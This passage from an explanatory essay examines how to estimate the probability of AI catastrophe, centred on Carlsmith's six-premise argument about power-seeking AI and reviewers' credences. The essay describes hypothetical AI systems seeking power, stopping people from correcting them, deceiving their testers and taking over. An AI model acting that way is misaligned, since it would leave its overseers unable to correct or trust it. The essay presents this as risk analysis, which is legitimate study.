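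The linear pool, or ordinary average, does better when people divide a catastrophe into parts. Suppose the sceptics split their 0.1% equally between extinction and other catastrophes, while the concerned group splits its 25% into 5% and 20%. The ordinary averages for the two parts are about 2.5% and 10%, which add up to the average for the whole. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.5% and 1.1%, which add up to 1.6%, but the same method gives 1.8% for the whole. A reader who used it to pool each event separately would get incoherent probabilities.

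Neither rule can give a result above the highest estimate or below the lowest, so both are unsuitable when people have independent evidence that points the same way. That is probably not the case here, since the two groups had read the same material and still disagreed about how to reason from it. This favours the linear pool, but the reader need not give the groups equal weight. If he thinks the concerned group has a one in ten chance of being right, the linear pool gives 2.6%, not far from the geometric mean. The weight matters as much as the formula, and he can't get it by counting the people on each side.

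## Long arguments that end in a probability

Readers can't tell who is right by counting people, so they may look at people's reasons instead. Most people who state a probability of AI catastrophe give only part of the reasoning behind it. Joe Carlsmith, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, gave a complete argument with a probability on every step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). More than 30 people have since put their own numbers into his argument.

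His method is decomposition. The author splits a claim into premises, gives each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

This equation holds for any three claims, but the result can be wrong if the probabilities are wrong, or too low if the conclusion could come true in some other way.

### The six premises

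The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also model the world well enough to work out what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". These are his credences from 2021:

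| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
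| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Much of the argument depends on instrumental convergence. Since power helps with almost any goal, even a system with a slightly wrong objective would have a reason to gain power and to stop people from correcting it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it up.

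Carlsmith is least sure about premises 3 and 5. One reason to accept premise 3 is that developers today search for systems that do well on measurable tests, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives those systems end up with. But a dangerous system also has to look good enough to deploy. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless the system actively deceives its testers, and he doesn't know how common such deception would be.

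The trillion dollars of damage in premise 5 is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, far less than the end of human control. A system trying to take over would need computing power, money and probably factories or human helpers, and it would be competing with people who had their own AI systems. Carlsmith also expects serious failures to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps worldwide bans.

### How firm the 5% is

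Carlsmith asks readers to treat his numbers as very tentative. He thinks the premises are too loosely worded to be proper forecasting questions. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

Small changes to the credences have a large effect if they all go the same way. A reader who raises every credence by a fifth, so that 40% becomes 48%, gets a final probability of 13.5% (with the last premise capped at 100%). A reader who divides every credence by 1.2, so that 40% becomes 33%, gets 1.7%. Their conclusions differ by a factor of eight, though few people could explain why 40% is a better estimate than either.

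If each credence were randomly too high or too low by a factor of 1.2, the errors would partly cancel, and the final probability would typically be wrong by a factor of only about 1.6. Errors in the same direction are more likely when they have a common cause. One possible cause Carlsmith mentions is that he talks about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues who, like him, are far more concerned about it than most people. He also suspects that predictions as specific as his usually turn out wrong.

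Other considerations suggest 5% is too low. AI systems could take power without all six premises being true, for instance if someone built them out of scientific curiosity when there was no strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His total also leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

He worried that the number of premises might affect the answer, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. So he also wrote a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. Because he tried to make the versions consistent, their agreement is only weak evidence that the number of premises doesn't matter.

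In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note about the change doesn't give new credences for the premises, so readers can't tell which premises he changed his mind about. He had told one reviewer he was considering a higher figure for premise 5, because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage from AI may already be close to losing control. Raising that credence alone from 40% to 80% would bring the total to 10.3%.

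### What other readers concluded

Open Philanthropy asked people with a wide range of views to review a draft, and 12 of them allowed it to publish their probabilities. They include the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace, the AI researchers and forecasters Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Neel Nanda, and two people who stayed anonymous. Nate Soares's review appeared on LessWrong as *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

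Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters review the report as well. Twenty-one superforecasters first made forecasts alone, then challenged each other's views and updated their forecasts in May 2023.

The numbered columns in the table give each reviewer's probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises, in per cent. The product is those six probabilities multiplied together, and the stated total is the reviewer's own overall probability.

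| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 69% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9% | 9% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5% | 5% |
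| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none | 1.7% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | none | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | none | under 0.001% |
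| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The highest total is more than three million times the lowest, although everyone had read the same argument. Most of the difference between Thorstad's total and the others comes from premises 3 and 5. If he had given each of those premises Carlsmith's 40%, his total would have been 0.7%, higher than Garfinkel's.

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* later criticised one of the supports for the argument. Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents with a wide range of goals will seek power. Thorstad raises five challenges to such proofs and applies them to two well-known ones, including one that Soares co-wrote. If he is right, those theorems don't support instrumental convergence. But instrumental convergence could still be true, and Carlsmith's case doesn't rely on the theorems, so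 this criticism alone would hardly move anyone from 40% to 0.1%.

The superforecasters thought the first half of Carlsmith's argument was more likely to be true than he did, and the second half far less likely. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. For the last three, their medians multiply to 0.5% and his estimates to 25%. They apparently think people will build dangerous systems and then keep them under control.

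Part of this gap comes from premise 6, that it would be terrible for humanity to lose power permanently. The superforecasters' median for it was 40%. Aschenbrenner gave it 50%, partly because he thought the AI systems' values might be only subtly wrong, or even better than ours. Carlsmith regards this as largely a question of ethics, on which a forecasting record is no reason to trust someone more. Without premise 6, the superforecasters' product is 0.5% and Carlsmith's is 5.4%, so they differ by a factor of 10 instead of 25.

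Soares and Carlsmith disagree about premise 5 mainly because they expect different things after a serious failure. Soares points out that COVID-19 cost $10 trillion and warned governments about pandemics, yet they still haven't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he thinks that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people and the world barely regained control, governments would respond with extreme measures, including research bans. Soares accepts that an event on that scale might change minds, but he doubts it will happen, because a system that could do so much damage could probably kill everyone.

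### Comparing the products with the totals

The table provides little evidence about whether decomposition lowers people's estimates. Most rows contain both a product and an overall probability from the same person, but nine of the 11 reviewers with a product gave an overall probability that matches it almost exactly. They presumably got the overall probability by multiplying, so these rows don't show what they would have said without the premises.

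Soares and Kokotajlo gave overall probabilities of catastrophe well above the products of the probabilities they gave Carlsmith's premises. Both had warned in their reviews that arguments with many steps produce probabilities that are too low, so they may have raised their overall probabilities to correct for this. They also thought catastrophe more likely than any other reviewer did, and may have been counting routes to catastrophe that Carlsmith's premises exclude.

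The superforecasters' median total was five times the product of their median premises. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because such a gap can arise even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people judge two premises. One says 20% and 100%, another says 100% and 20%, and the last says 20% for both. Multiplying each person's two numbers gives 20%, 20% and 4%, with a median of 20%. But the median for each premise is also 20%, and the product of those medians is only 4%.

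Individual answers avoid this problem, but some are hard to interpret. One superforecaster's probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.3%, exactly the total that person stated. Another's multiply to about 0.0002%, but the recorded total is "20% or around 0%".

The superforecasters also answered two broader questions, giving a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070 and, if so, a 6% chance that it would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, about 12 times the product of the six premises. The extra 130 years could explain much of the difference, as could the change from APS systems to general intelligence.

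In a proper test, an organiser would randomly ask half of the readers for a single overall probability and the other half for a probability for each of the six premises, then compare the average overall probability with the average product. Neither review did this. Good Judgment did ask its forecasters whether their product differed from what they would have said directly, but someone who has just thought through six premises can't easily recover their original impression. Even a randomised test would show only whether the format changes people's answers. To find out which format is more accurate, the organiser would have to ask about events whose outcomes will be known within a few years.

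### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks decomposition is so misleading that nobody should use it. He calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example, in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of at most about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

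Silver knew that each probability should assume success in the earlier stages. But people don't change their minds enough when they only imagine those successes. A candidate who has won the early primaries has shown that voters like him, which should raise his chance in all the later ones. Correcting the last two stages wouldn't have changed Silver's forecast much, though. With 75% for the last two together and 50% for each of the first four, Trump's chance would still have been 4.7%. Arbital concedes that a low forecast in August may have been reasonable.

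The error becomes much larger when the same hidden factor affects every stage. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments and companies are incompetent at handling AI. If they are, each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true, and if they aren't, each has a 10% chance. Before learning anything, you should give each premise 50%, and six of those multiply to 1.6%. But the correct probability that all six are true is

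0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 26.6%

This is 17 times as high. Decomposition would give the same figure if you used the right conditional probabilities, which are 50%, 82%, 89% and then about 90% for each of the rest. But someone who wants to seem modest will be reluctant to write down four numbers near 90% in a row.

Soares applies this criticism to Carlsmith. If people give every step about 50%, an argument with n steps will end near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever it is about. Six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares suspects that the 5% mostly reflects this habit. As he predicted, his own estimate was higher with three premises (77%) than with six (69%), but one person's quick estimates, made with the bias in mind, are weak evidence.

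Carlsmith replied that some predictions do require many separate things to be true, and that it is right to multiply their probabilities. An example is the prediction that you will win the lottery, then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thinks at least three of his claims are separate in this way: that powerful AI arrives, that making it safe is hard, and that people fail to do so. He agreed that a common cause could link them, but the common causes he found most convincing were mostly about whose reasoning to trust. For example, if AI arrives early and proves dangerous, that suggests Yudkowsky is right about AI in general, but it doesn't mean that early arrival makes the technical problem harder.

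Ignoring dependence between premises can also make the product too high. If a trillion dollars of damage frightened governments into acting, premise 4 would make premise 5 less likely, and anyone who overlooked this reaction would overestimate the risk. So the direction of the error depends on how the premises of the particular argument are connected.

Jeff Kaufman defends the method against a similar attack in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He had used it to estimate the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen at death could later be revived. Yudkowsky cited this estimate as another example of the fallacy, and one of his complaints is that sceptics are tempted to keep adding stages. Kaufman replied that he had wanted cryonics to work and had chosen in advance the probability at which he would sign up. He thinks that working through the stages helps people who would otherwise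 be too optimistic about a plan. Two examples of failure can't show that staged estimates are usually worse than direct ones, especially when a critic of the method picked both.

### What survival requires

Soares also objects that Carlsmith breaks only the catastrophe into steps. Someone could just as well list what humanity needs in order to survive. In Soares's example, people need at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem has to be fairly easy, and researchers have to take it seriously and be competent. A person trying to sound moderate might give these 50%, 75% and 60%. They multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. (Soares doesn't endorse these particular numbers.)

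Carlsmith also restated his argument as a case for survival, ending with a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares points out that this version can't correct the bias, because humanity still survives if any one of the premises for catastrophe fails. Assigning moderate probabilities to the premises therefore makes survival look very likely, just as it makes catastrophe look unlikely in the original.

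Carlsmith answered that the survival argument depends on whether humanity really needs all three conditions. It might survive with less than 20 years of preparation, or with mediocre researchers if the problem is easy enough. Let s be the chance of survival when at least one condition is missing, and assume that people survive if all three are met. The total chance of survival is then

22.5% + 77.5% × s

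If s is zero, the probability of catastrophe is 77.5%. For that probability to match Carlsmith's 5%, s would have to be about 93%. So readers who accept both the sample figures and Carlsmith's conclusion must believe that humanity would almost always survive without one of the things on Soares's list. They can then ask whether they believe this, a question they might not have thought of from Carlsmith's version alone.

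Lifland made a related complaint. He thinks people should approach AI the way players approach a strategy board game, by looking for a position from which they will probably win. Humanity has to reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that takes over, so it isn't enough for one company to build a safe one. Suppose 20 developers each have a 5% chance of deploying a system that takes over. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, whereas a reader imagining a typical developer would put the risk at 5%.

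The 64% is too high if a single law or safety technique would stop all 20 developers, and too low if there will eventually be many more of them. Carlsmith agreed that humanity needs to reach a state in which nobody will deploy such systems. But he worried that estimating the chance of a good future would mean also considering misuse of AI, risks unrelated to AI, and outcomes that are merely disappointing. Lifland replied that a reader can leave those out and still ask which situations would be stable enough to prevent a takeover.

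Thinking about survival doesn't always favour the pessimists. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses an argument with only two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that they will then destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The first could be false because progress hits a scientific barrier or people ban the research. The second could be false because powerful systems turn out to have harmless goals or people manage to detect and disable the dangerous ones. If any one of these four defences is enough, and each has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones failed, the probability of destruction is about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, the probability is about 66%.

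Much therefore depends on whether humanity needs all of its defences to work or just one. The answer can also depend on the period, because a defence that seems sufficient on its own has to keep working every year. The argument that Svarc discusses covers the next few thousand years. If a ban has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has only a 37% chance of lasting a century.

### When more detail raises a probability

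Decomposition can also push estimates up. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described this opposite bias in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that the same event can seem more or less likely depending on its description. On their theory, a person compares the support s for a description A with the support for its alternative B:

judged probability of A = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

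People tend to judge an event more probable when its parts are listed explicitly, because the list reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the others easier to imagine. In one experiment, students put the probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Another group gave separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which together cover the same deaths, and their averages added up to 73%.

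Similarly, a writer who lists ways AI could cause a catastrophe, such as engineered diseases, hacked power grids, automated weapons and a gradual loss of control, will probably get a higher estimate from readers than one who simply asks about catastrophe. If a reader gives each of six independent routes only a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 47%. The same effect may explain why the median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was higher when the question named loss of control as the cause.

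An optimist can therefore lower the estimate by listing steps that must all happen, and a pessimist can raise it by listing routes that would each be enough. We can't assume that this bias cancels the one Yudkowsky describes, since nobody knows how large either is for a question like this one. Readers can partly protect themselves by working in both directions, as with the survival argument, and looking for where their answers conflict.

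### Using the premises

Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both put the overall risk at about 2% in their reviews, but a reader can see from their estimates for each premise that they have different reasons. Wallace gives APS systems only a 10% chance of existing by 2070, but expects a lot of damage if they are hard to make safe. The engineer is 90% sure they will exist but gives premise 4 only a 10% chance, because early failures would probably lead people to fix the problem before it caused so much damage.

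If Wallace and the engineer both learned that APS systems had arrived, and changed none of their other estimates, Wallace's product would rise from 1.7% to 17%, and the engineer's from 2.3% to only 2.5%. A trillion-dollar accident would alarm the engineer far more. Someone who had heard only "2%" from each would think they agreed, and couldn't predict how either would respond to such news.

A reader can replace Carlsmith's numbers in the same way. AI improved faster than forecasters expected in the years after he wrote, so a reader today may want to raise the probability of premise 1. Setting it to 100% raises Carlsmith's overall estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. The reader should then recheck the later premises, since they may depend on when the systems arrive. Soares, for example, would be much more hopeful if the systems arrived after 2070, because people would have had longer to prepare.

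Premises also let people agree about a policy when they disagree about the total. Suppose a licensing law would lower the probability of premise 4 from 65% to 45% without changing the others, which would reduce Carlsmith's total by about 31%. Someone who shared his view of premise 4 but gave much lower numbers elsewhere would also expect a 31% reduction, from a smaller total. They could work out whether the law would have that effect without first settling whether the risk is 5% or 0.5%.

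A reader can use Carlsmith's argument without trusting his probabilities. Someone who rejects instrumental convergence can lower the probability of premise 3 and keep the rest, and someone who thinks humanity's loss of power would be bad enough in itself can drop premise 6. Readers who distrust long theoretical arguments, as the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration did, can at least say which step seems weakest. But replacing the numbers helps only if the argument as a whole is sound, and even then Carlsmith's choice of steps will influence the answer.

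## Discounting an argument for its own errors

A reader can replace every number in Carlsmith's argument with a better one and still get the wrong answer, because the argument may have a flaw that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for this. They had physics in mind, since critics had claimed that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth, but the formula applies to any argument that ends in a probability. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

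P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

An argument provides only P(X, given A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader has to supply the probability that the argument is sound, and the probability they would give the catastrophe if they knew it was unsound.

Ord and his co-authors give the example of a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it does. The probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

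### Correcting high and low estimates

The formula moves every estimate towards the fallback, so it lowers high estimates and raises very low ones:

| Probability if the argument is sound | Chance that it is sound | Fallback | Reader's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 1% | 15.5% |
| 30% | 10% | 1% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| 0.001% | 90% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.001% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.011% |

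A reader who gives the argument for a 30% probability of catastrophe an even chance of being sound ends up at about half that figure. The 0.001% estimate changes much more in proportion. If the reader is 90% sure that the argument for it is sound, but would otherwise put the probability at 5%, the estimate rises 500-fold, to about 0.5%.

Ord and colleagues say that correcting for the chance that an argument is wrong makes little difference to moderate risks, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%. This holds only if the argument is very unlikely to be wrong. Few people should be that sure of an argument about machines that nobody has built, so for most people the correction matters even when the estimate is 30%.

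Discounting an argument for its own errors matters most to people who confidently deny a risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a conference talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the argument had only one chance in a billion of being flawed, and a flaw left only one chance in a billion of disaster, the total would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is far higher than 10⁻⁴⁰. The superforecasters who gave extinction by AI a probability of exactly zero have the same problem. Extinction by AI may be impossible if everything they believe about AI is true, but they can't be certain that all of it is.

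### Where the fallback comes from

In the bottom two rows of the table, the reader's probability depends almost entirely on the fallback. Lowering the fallback from 5% to 0.1% divides the reader's probability by 46. Ord and colleagues call the fallback the hardest term to estimate. In their example, society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider. Since 6.5 billion people were alive at the time, the probability of destroying the Earth must stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument has one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the fallback has to be below 0.15%. They doubted that anyone could justify a figure that low without a further argument.

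If an argument fails, the obvious probability to fall back on is the one the reader held before he heard it, though the failure can itself be evidence. He might reasonably go below that probability if the best case for AI catastrophe failed after years of scrutiny, or above it if a company's case that its system was safe failed. Some dangers may also fall outside the argument. Carlsmith leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI, for instance, so a flaw in his reasoning would not make those less likely.

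How much to discount an argument also depends on what "unsound" means. An argument for 30% contains a mistake if the evidence supports 25%, but a reader who rejected it and fell back to 1% would make a much bigger one. Ord and his co-authors avoid this problem by asking whether a theory or model is adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose, rather than exactly correct.

The fallback also brings back the dispute about priors. Imagine that an optimist and a pessimist both give Carlsmith's argument for 5% an even chance of being sound. If the optimist's fallback is 1% and the pessimist's is 40%, she ends at 3% and he ends at 22.5%. Their answers differ by a factor of more than seven, even though they trust the argument equally.

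### How often arguments fail

The chance that an argument is sound is easier to study, because people have made many arguments and some have turned out to be wrong. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a general theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a failed theory. He worked from the rate at which the planet loses heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay adds heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out lithium-7's contribution, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where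 another expected metric ones.

Errors in published research are common enough to be a concern. One statistical analysis suggested that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many mistakes never lead to a retraction. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

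Long arguments have more places to go wrong. A 1999 paper took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of an American collider turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion a year. If each step had only one chance in 10,000 of containing a mistake, the paper would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one, far more than the risk it estimated. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural particle collisions, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so the flaw did not overturn the conclusion that the collider was safe.

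None of these rates transfers easily to AI. Carlsmith's calculation is one line of multiplication that anyone can check, so any error is almost certainly in the theory, such as instrumental convergence, or in the model, meaning his choice of premises. Nobody has counted how often arguments of this kind are sound, so a reader who gives one a 50% chance is guessing, though that guess may still be closer to the truth than assuming 100%.

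The formula can also account for the chance that the correction itself is mistaken. Even if there were a 90% chance that we should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk would still rise to about one in ten million. Similarly, a reader who seriously doubts that AI forecasts should be corrected for error should still move a very low estimate most of the way to the corrected one on a logarithmic scale, unless they are almost sure the correction is a mistake.

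### Shrinking a conclusion towards a prior

An argument is more often roughly right than either sound or worthless, the two cases considered so far. Its likely error grows with the number of doubtful steps. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a way to handle this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was writing about rough estimates of how much good a charity does. His first example is that a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is a safer choice than one with three reviews averaging 5.

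The website BeerAdvocate dealt with this by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. With these added, three five-star reviews produce a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls a noisy estimate towards what was expected beforehand, and pulls it further when the estimate is based on less information.

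Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the general version for Karnofsky. The reader has a bell-shaped prior for some quantity, and an estimate of it with a bell-shaped error. After combining them, his best guess is the average of the two centres, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

new centre = (prior centre ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

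To use this for AI catastrophe, it helps to measure odds on a base-10 logarithmic scale. On this scale −3 means odds of 1 to 1,000, and each unit is a factor of ten. Take a reader whose prior centres on −3, a probability of about 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 1. He then reads an argument that ends at −0.5, or 24%. Every step of the argument adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a factor of about three in the odds. Independent variances add up, so the longer the argument, the less it moves him:

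| Steps in the argument | Standard deviation of its total error | Where the reader ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9.1% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.7% |
| 16 | 2 | 0.3% |

When the argument has four steps, its error is as large as the reader's own uncertainty, so he moves halfway from −3 to −0.5. When it has sixteen, he moves only a fifth of the way, even though he hasn't found a mistake in either version.

These figures hold only if the errors are independent. If the author's optimism or pessimism affects every step in the same direction, four errors of 0.5 add up to a standard deviation of 2, and the reader should trust the four-step argument no more than the sixteen-step one with independent errors. Sixteen steps that all shared the same error would hardly move the reader from 0.1%.

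The formula also assumes that errors are as likely to be upward as downward. That can be false even if every author is unbiased, because readers don't see a random selection of arguments. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the highest of several unbiased estimates will usually be too high. Suppose ten writers estimate the same risk, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1 in the base-10 log of the odds. On average, the most alarming estimate will overstate the odds by a factor of about 35, and the most reassuring will understate them by as much. A reader who gets his arguments from social media may see mainly these two. If Yudkowsky is right about the multiple-stage fallacy, long arguments also have a downward bias, which the reader should correct before shrinking any estimate.

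A long argument can still be reliable. The table treats every step as a link that the conclusion needs, but some steps are checks. If four independent lines of reasoning each lead to 24%, each with an error of 1, their average has an error of only 0.5 and the reader ends at 9.1%, not 1.7%. The safety analysis that Mangano co-wrote is similar. Its first argument is that any black holes from the collider would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and natural collisions would already have shown whether charged ones were dangerous. If even that failed, the long survival of dense stars would still suggest that the Earth was safe. Each part still applies if the one before it fails, so the extra length makes the whole more reliable. Karnofsky likewise gives more weight to a conclusion when several unrelated analyses support it.

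Finally, a reader shouldn't discount an estimate that already includes the discount. A commenter under *how much do you believe your results* describes people who measure some of a project's effects and rely on their prior for the rest. Their result is already their best guess, so shrinking it again would be a mistake. Similarly, a researcher who says "my p(doom) is 20%" may have reached 60% by argument, then lowered it because she distrusts long arguments.

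### Flat discounts and the shape of the prior

Karnofsky designed shrinkage as an alternative to flat discounts, in which people multiply a doubtful estimate by 10% or 1% to be cautious. His example is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people unless you hand over some money. Suppose the stranger's claim makes paying worth X, in units where the values of ordinary actions vary by about 1. If you discount the claim for a 99.99% chance that it is nonsense, paying is still worth 0.0001 × X, and the stranger can always overcome the discount by naming a larger X. If you instead treat the claim as an estimate with an error as large as X itself, the shrinkage formula makes paying worth X ÷ (X² + 1). That is about 0.1 when X is 10 and 0.01 when X is 100, so a more extravagant claim should move you less.

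Toby Ord replied under the GiveWell post that he too would adjust estimates towards a prior, but that a bell-shaped prior was wrong for the mugger and for the disasters in his own paper. Karnofsky was criticising a kind of flat discount that he thought Ord's paper used. The disagreement is about how rare extreme truths are. Under a bell-shaped prior, they are so rare that an extreme conclusion is nearly always a mistake. If they are more common, a reader should sometimes accept an extreme conclusion.

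This affects the 24% argument too. The reader's bell-shaped prior gave only a 0.6% chance that the evidence supports odds as high as −0.5, so he had almost ruled out the conclusion before reading the argument. The pessimist will object that nothing in human history justifies being 99.4% sure that the evidence supports lower odds, since nobody has built machines more capable than people before. The sceptic can answer that people have often predicted the end of the world, and that anyone whose prior gave each prediction serious weight would have been wrong every time. A reader who finds both points reasonable should probably use a wider prior. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, he would end the four-step argument at 9.1%.

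### One long chain or several perspectives

Some people respond to the weakness of long arguments by refusing to rely on any single argument. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky contrasts two ways of making a decision. In sequence thinking, you use one model of the world, break the question into parts, make a best guess on each and accept whatever follows. Carlsmith's six-premise argument is a clear example of this. In cluster thinking, you look at the question from several perspectives, such as a model, expert opinion and the record of similar ideas, and limit how much any uncertain one can count.

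Karnofsky's example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does research towards colonising space. A sequence thinker might estimate the value of space colonisation and then cut it by 95% for being speculative, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% for expert opinion and 95% for the poor record of such charities. Those cuts divide the estimate by 8,000, but the space charity still wins if the estimate started high enough. A cluster thinker would count the calculation as one uncertain point in favour of space, against several firmer points in favour of vaccines, even if the estimated value of space colonisation were a million times higher.

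One reason to use cluster thinking is that a single bad estimate can easily ruin a chain of reasoning. Robin Hanson once gave ten conditions for cryonics to work and put each at 50 to 80%. If the right figure for even one of them is one in 100,000, or if he missed a condition that unlikely, his conclusion is badly wrong. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasters usually combine several models and become suspicious when one differs wildly from the rest. He also imagines a drunk person who has reasoned that he should jump from a height. The drunk should distrust the plan even if he can't find the faulty step, because he would be looking for it with the same impaired judgment. Expert opinion is similarly useful because it often indicates where arguments you haven't thought of would lead.

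Karnofsky still values sequence thinking, and says that the world needs more of it. A chain of premises is easy to discuss and correct, whereas a cluster thinker often can't say what produced his judgment. Conventional opinion and past experience also count against anything truly new, and someone who always gave them the most weight would never discover when these were wrong. Karnofsky admits he was slow to accept several ideas he later considered important, including some effective altruists' views about global catastrophes. They had seemed to him naive chains of logic, and he hadn't realised how much research lay behind them.

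The sceptics and the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration differed in much this way. Cluster thinking doesn't imply a low p(doom), however. Karnofsky says that it often leads to a decision without settling what the person believes, and that it doesn't turn speculative probabilities into very low ones. If a sceptic sets Carlsmith's argument aside as too uncertain, her estimate depends on the other perspectives. These include surveys in which researchers' median was 5 or 10%, which would raise many people's estimates, and a historical record with no such catastrophe.

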